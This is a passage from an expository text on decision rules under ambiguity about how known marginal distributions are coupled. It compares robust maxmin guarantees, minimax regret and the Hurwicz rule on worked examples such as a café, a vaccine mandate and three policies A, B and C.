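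When one policy alone has the highest guarantee, as B does among A, B and C, there is nothing left to choose in the second step. Mishra and colleagues therefore also consider a longer shortlist of every policy whose guarantee is at least some fraction of the highest. If the decision-maker accepts 80% of B's guarantee, she can run A with probability 0.2 and B otherwise. This guarantees 0.72, and she expects 0.96 if t is 0.12 and 1.08 if t is 0.18.

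### Guarantees that fail just outside the set

A guarantee holds for every distribution in the decision-maker's set, but it may fail badly for distributions just outside that set. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, give the example of a seller who knows only that the median buyer values her good at $50. Her best guarantee comes from charging $50, which at least half of buyers will pay, so she earns at least $25 per buyer. But if the median is $49.99, she might sell nothing.

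They call a guarantee *robust* if a policy still approximately achieves it under every distribution close to the set. Two distributions are close if changing most people's characteristics slightly, and perhaps a few people's a lot, turns one into the other. Many well-known maxmin policies fail this test, usually because they are fitted exactly to a worst-case distribution concentrated on a few points. They prove that, in a broad class of problems with payments, the guarantee is either trivial or not robust if the worst-case distribution has finitely many points.

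The danger is smaller when the marginals are known. Carroll's separate prices give a robust guarantee as long as no group of buyers values a good at exactly its price. This is because revenue from each good jumps only at its own price, and the marginals determine how many buyers have that value, whatever the coupling. For the concert tickets, whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, lowering every buyer's value by $1 reduces the guarantee only from $50 to $49.

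The condition fails for the café because half of customers value tea at exactly $1, and half value cake at exactly $1. If the owner charges $1 for each and those customers really value them at 99 cents, she earns $1 per customer instead of $2. Prices of 98 cents would earn $1.96 whether the true value is $1 or 99 cents, so she can guard against this error for 4 cents per customer.

The problem does not arise in the health example. People are either ill or not, so an error in the marginals can only change the shares, and a small change in the shares changes a guarantee only slightly. Ball and Kattwinkel point out that their test is uninformative for discrete problems like this one unless the values themselves might be slightly wrong, as with tea at 99 cents.

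A small estimation error can still change which policy is best under the maxmin rule. In the vaccine example, a regulator who knows only the average external benefit imposes a mandate if it is above 0.18. If she estimates 0.19 and the truth is 0.17, she wrongly imposes the mandate, but the loss is small, because the mandate guarantees 0.07 and doing nothing guarantees 0.08.

When the guarantee does collapse, Ball and Kattwinkel recommend adding every distribution within a fixed distance of the original set and solving the problem again. The new guarantee is always robust. Fan and colleagues similarly allow for errors in each marginal.

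### Minimax regret

The oldest alternative to the maxmin rule is *minimax regret*, which selects the policy whose largest regret across couplings is smallest. The *regret* of a policy under a coupling is the welfare of the best available policy for that coupling minus the policy's own welfare.

Suppose that only A and B are available. A's largest regret is 0.9, at t = 0, where A yields 0 and B yields 0.9. B's largest regret is 2.1, at t = 0.3, where A yields 3 and B yields 0.9. Minimax regret therefore selects A, whereas the maxmin rule selects B.

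If the decision-maker can use a lottery that runs A with probability λ, her regret is 0.9λ at t = 0 and 2.1(1 − λ) at t = 0.3. Her maximum regret is smallest when these are equal, at λ = 0.7, where it is 0.63. When A yields 1,000 units instead of 10, the same calculation gives λ = 0.997, so the minimax-regret choice does depend on the stakes. Minimax regret also breaks the tie between A and doing nothing, since in that comparison choosing A leads to no regret and doing nothing leads to a regret of up to 3.

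The calculation remains manageable in larger problems. The largest regret of policy a is

max over a′ of max over π in Π of E_π[w(a′, X, Y) − w(a, X, Y)],

so the analyst can solve one transport problem for each alternative a′ and take the largest answer. With ten policies, that means nine transport problems for each policy she evaluates.

The main objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two policies can depend on a third that nobody chooses. When C is also available, the best policy yields 3 at both t = 0 and t = 0.3. A's largest regret rises to 3, C's is also 3, and B's stays at 2.1. A decision-maker who uses minimax regret therefore switches from A to B when C is added, even though she turns C down. This never happens under the maxmin rule, because each policy's score is independent of the alternatives. Whether the switch is irrational depends on whether it is sensible to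 care about missed opportunities. If it is, C is relevant because it adds an opportunity that she could miss.

Regret guarantees can also fail when the assumptions are slightly wrong. Ball and Kattwinkel consider a seller who knows only that a buyer values her good at between $50 and $100. The best random price keeps her regret, the revenue she loses by not charging exactly the buyer's value, to at most about $35. But that price is never below $50, so if the buyer's value is slightly below $50, she sells nothing and her regret rises to almost $50.

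### The Hurwicz rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring a policy by α times its worst-case value plus (1 − α) times its best-case value. Policy A then scores 3(1 − α) and policy B scores 0.9, so the decision-maker chooses A if α is below 0.7. At α = 1 the rule is the maxmin rule.

The rule can rank a hedge below the policies it combines. Policies A and C both score 3(1 − α), while the fair lottery between them scores 1.5 for every α. If α is 0.4, she values A and C at 1.8 each and prefers either one to the lottery, even though the lottery's value is the same at every coupling. This violates the uncertainty-aversion axiom, and in this example the violation occurs whenever α is below ½. The rule also considers only the best and worst cases, so a policy that does well at almost every coupling scores the same as one that does well at a single coupling, provided that their best and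 worst cases match. There is also no obvious way to choose α.

The table shows what each rule selects in the running example. The last row is for a decision-maker who assumes independence and maximises expected welfare.

| Rule | A or B | Lotteries over A and B | A, B or C | Lotteries over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | B | B | B | Half A, half C |
| Minimax regret | A | 70% A, 30% B | B | Half A, half C |
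| Hurwicz, α = 0.6 | A | A | A or C | Half A, half C |
| Expected welfare at t = 0.12 | A | A | C | C |

The first three rules agree once the decision-maker can use lotteries over all three policies, because A and C hedge each other so well. To choose between A and B alone, someone willing to put probabilities on t only has to judge whether its mean is above 0.09, which is easier than it looks from the table. People who could not agree on a distribution might well agree on that.

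### Regret and the use of data

Some economists prefer minimax regret for learning problems because the maxmin rule often leads a decision-maker to ignore a signal whose relation to the outcome is unknown. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, argue that under the maxmin rule nature would always make the data uninformative, so the decision-maker would ignore them. Under minimax regret, ignoring data that could have been very informative counts as a mistake.

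In the simplest case, a state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a single signal matches it with an unknown probability between ½ and 1. After a signal of 1, the right belief that the state is 1 is ½ if the signal is useless and 1 if it is perfect. The rule that minimises the largest squared error moves to ¾, which is never more than ¼ from the right belief. With many signals, the worst case is that each one is only slightly informative, which keeps the decision-maker uncertain. If the signals' true quality is fixed and better than useless, she still learns the state eventually, though more slowly than someone who knew the quality.

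This argument carries over to couplings only in part, because Che and colleagues assume that the signal never points the wrong way. In the earlier task of predicting Y from X, Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Always predicting 1 is wrong a third of the time, and the best rule in hindsight is wrong at least a sixth of the time. If the coupling is entirely unknown, the largest regret from ignoring X is therefore 1/6. No rule that uses X does better, since any response to X that helps under one coupling hurts under the coupling with the two values of X swapped. The minimax-regret rule therefore ignores X too.

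Now suppose that the decision-maker knows that X and Y are not negatively related, but not how strongly they are related. The worst case for the maxmin rule is still independence, so she can still ignore X. Under minimax regret, she should use it. If X is 1, she should predict 1 however strong the relationship is. If X is 0, the probability that Y is 1 could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, and she minimizes her largest regret by tossing a fair coin. Compared with always predicting 1, this halves her largest regret, from 1/6 to 1/12, but raises her error rate from 1/3 to 5/12 if X and Y are independent.
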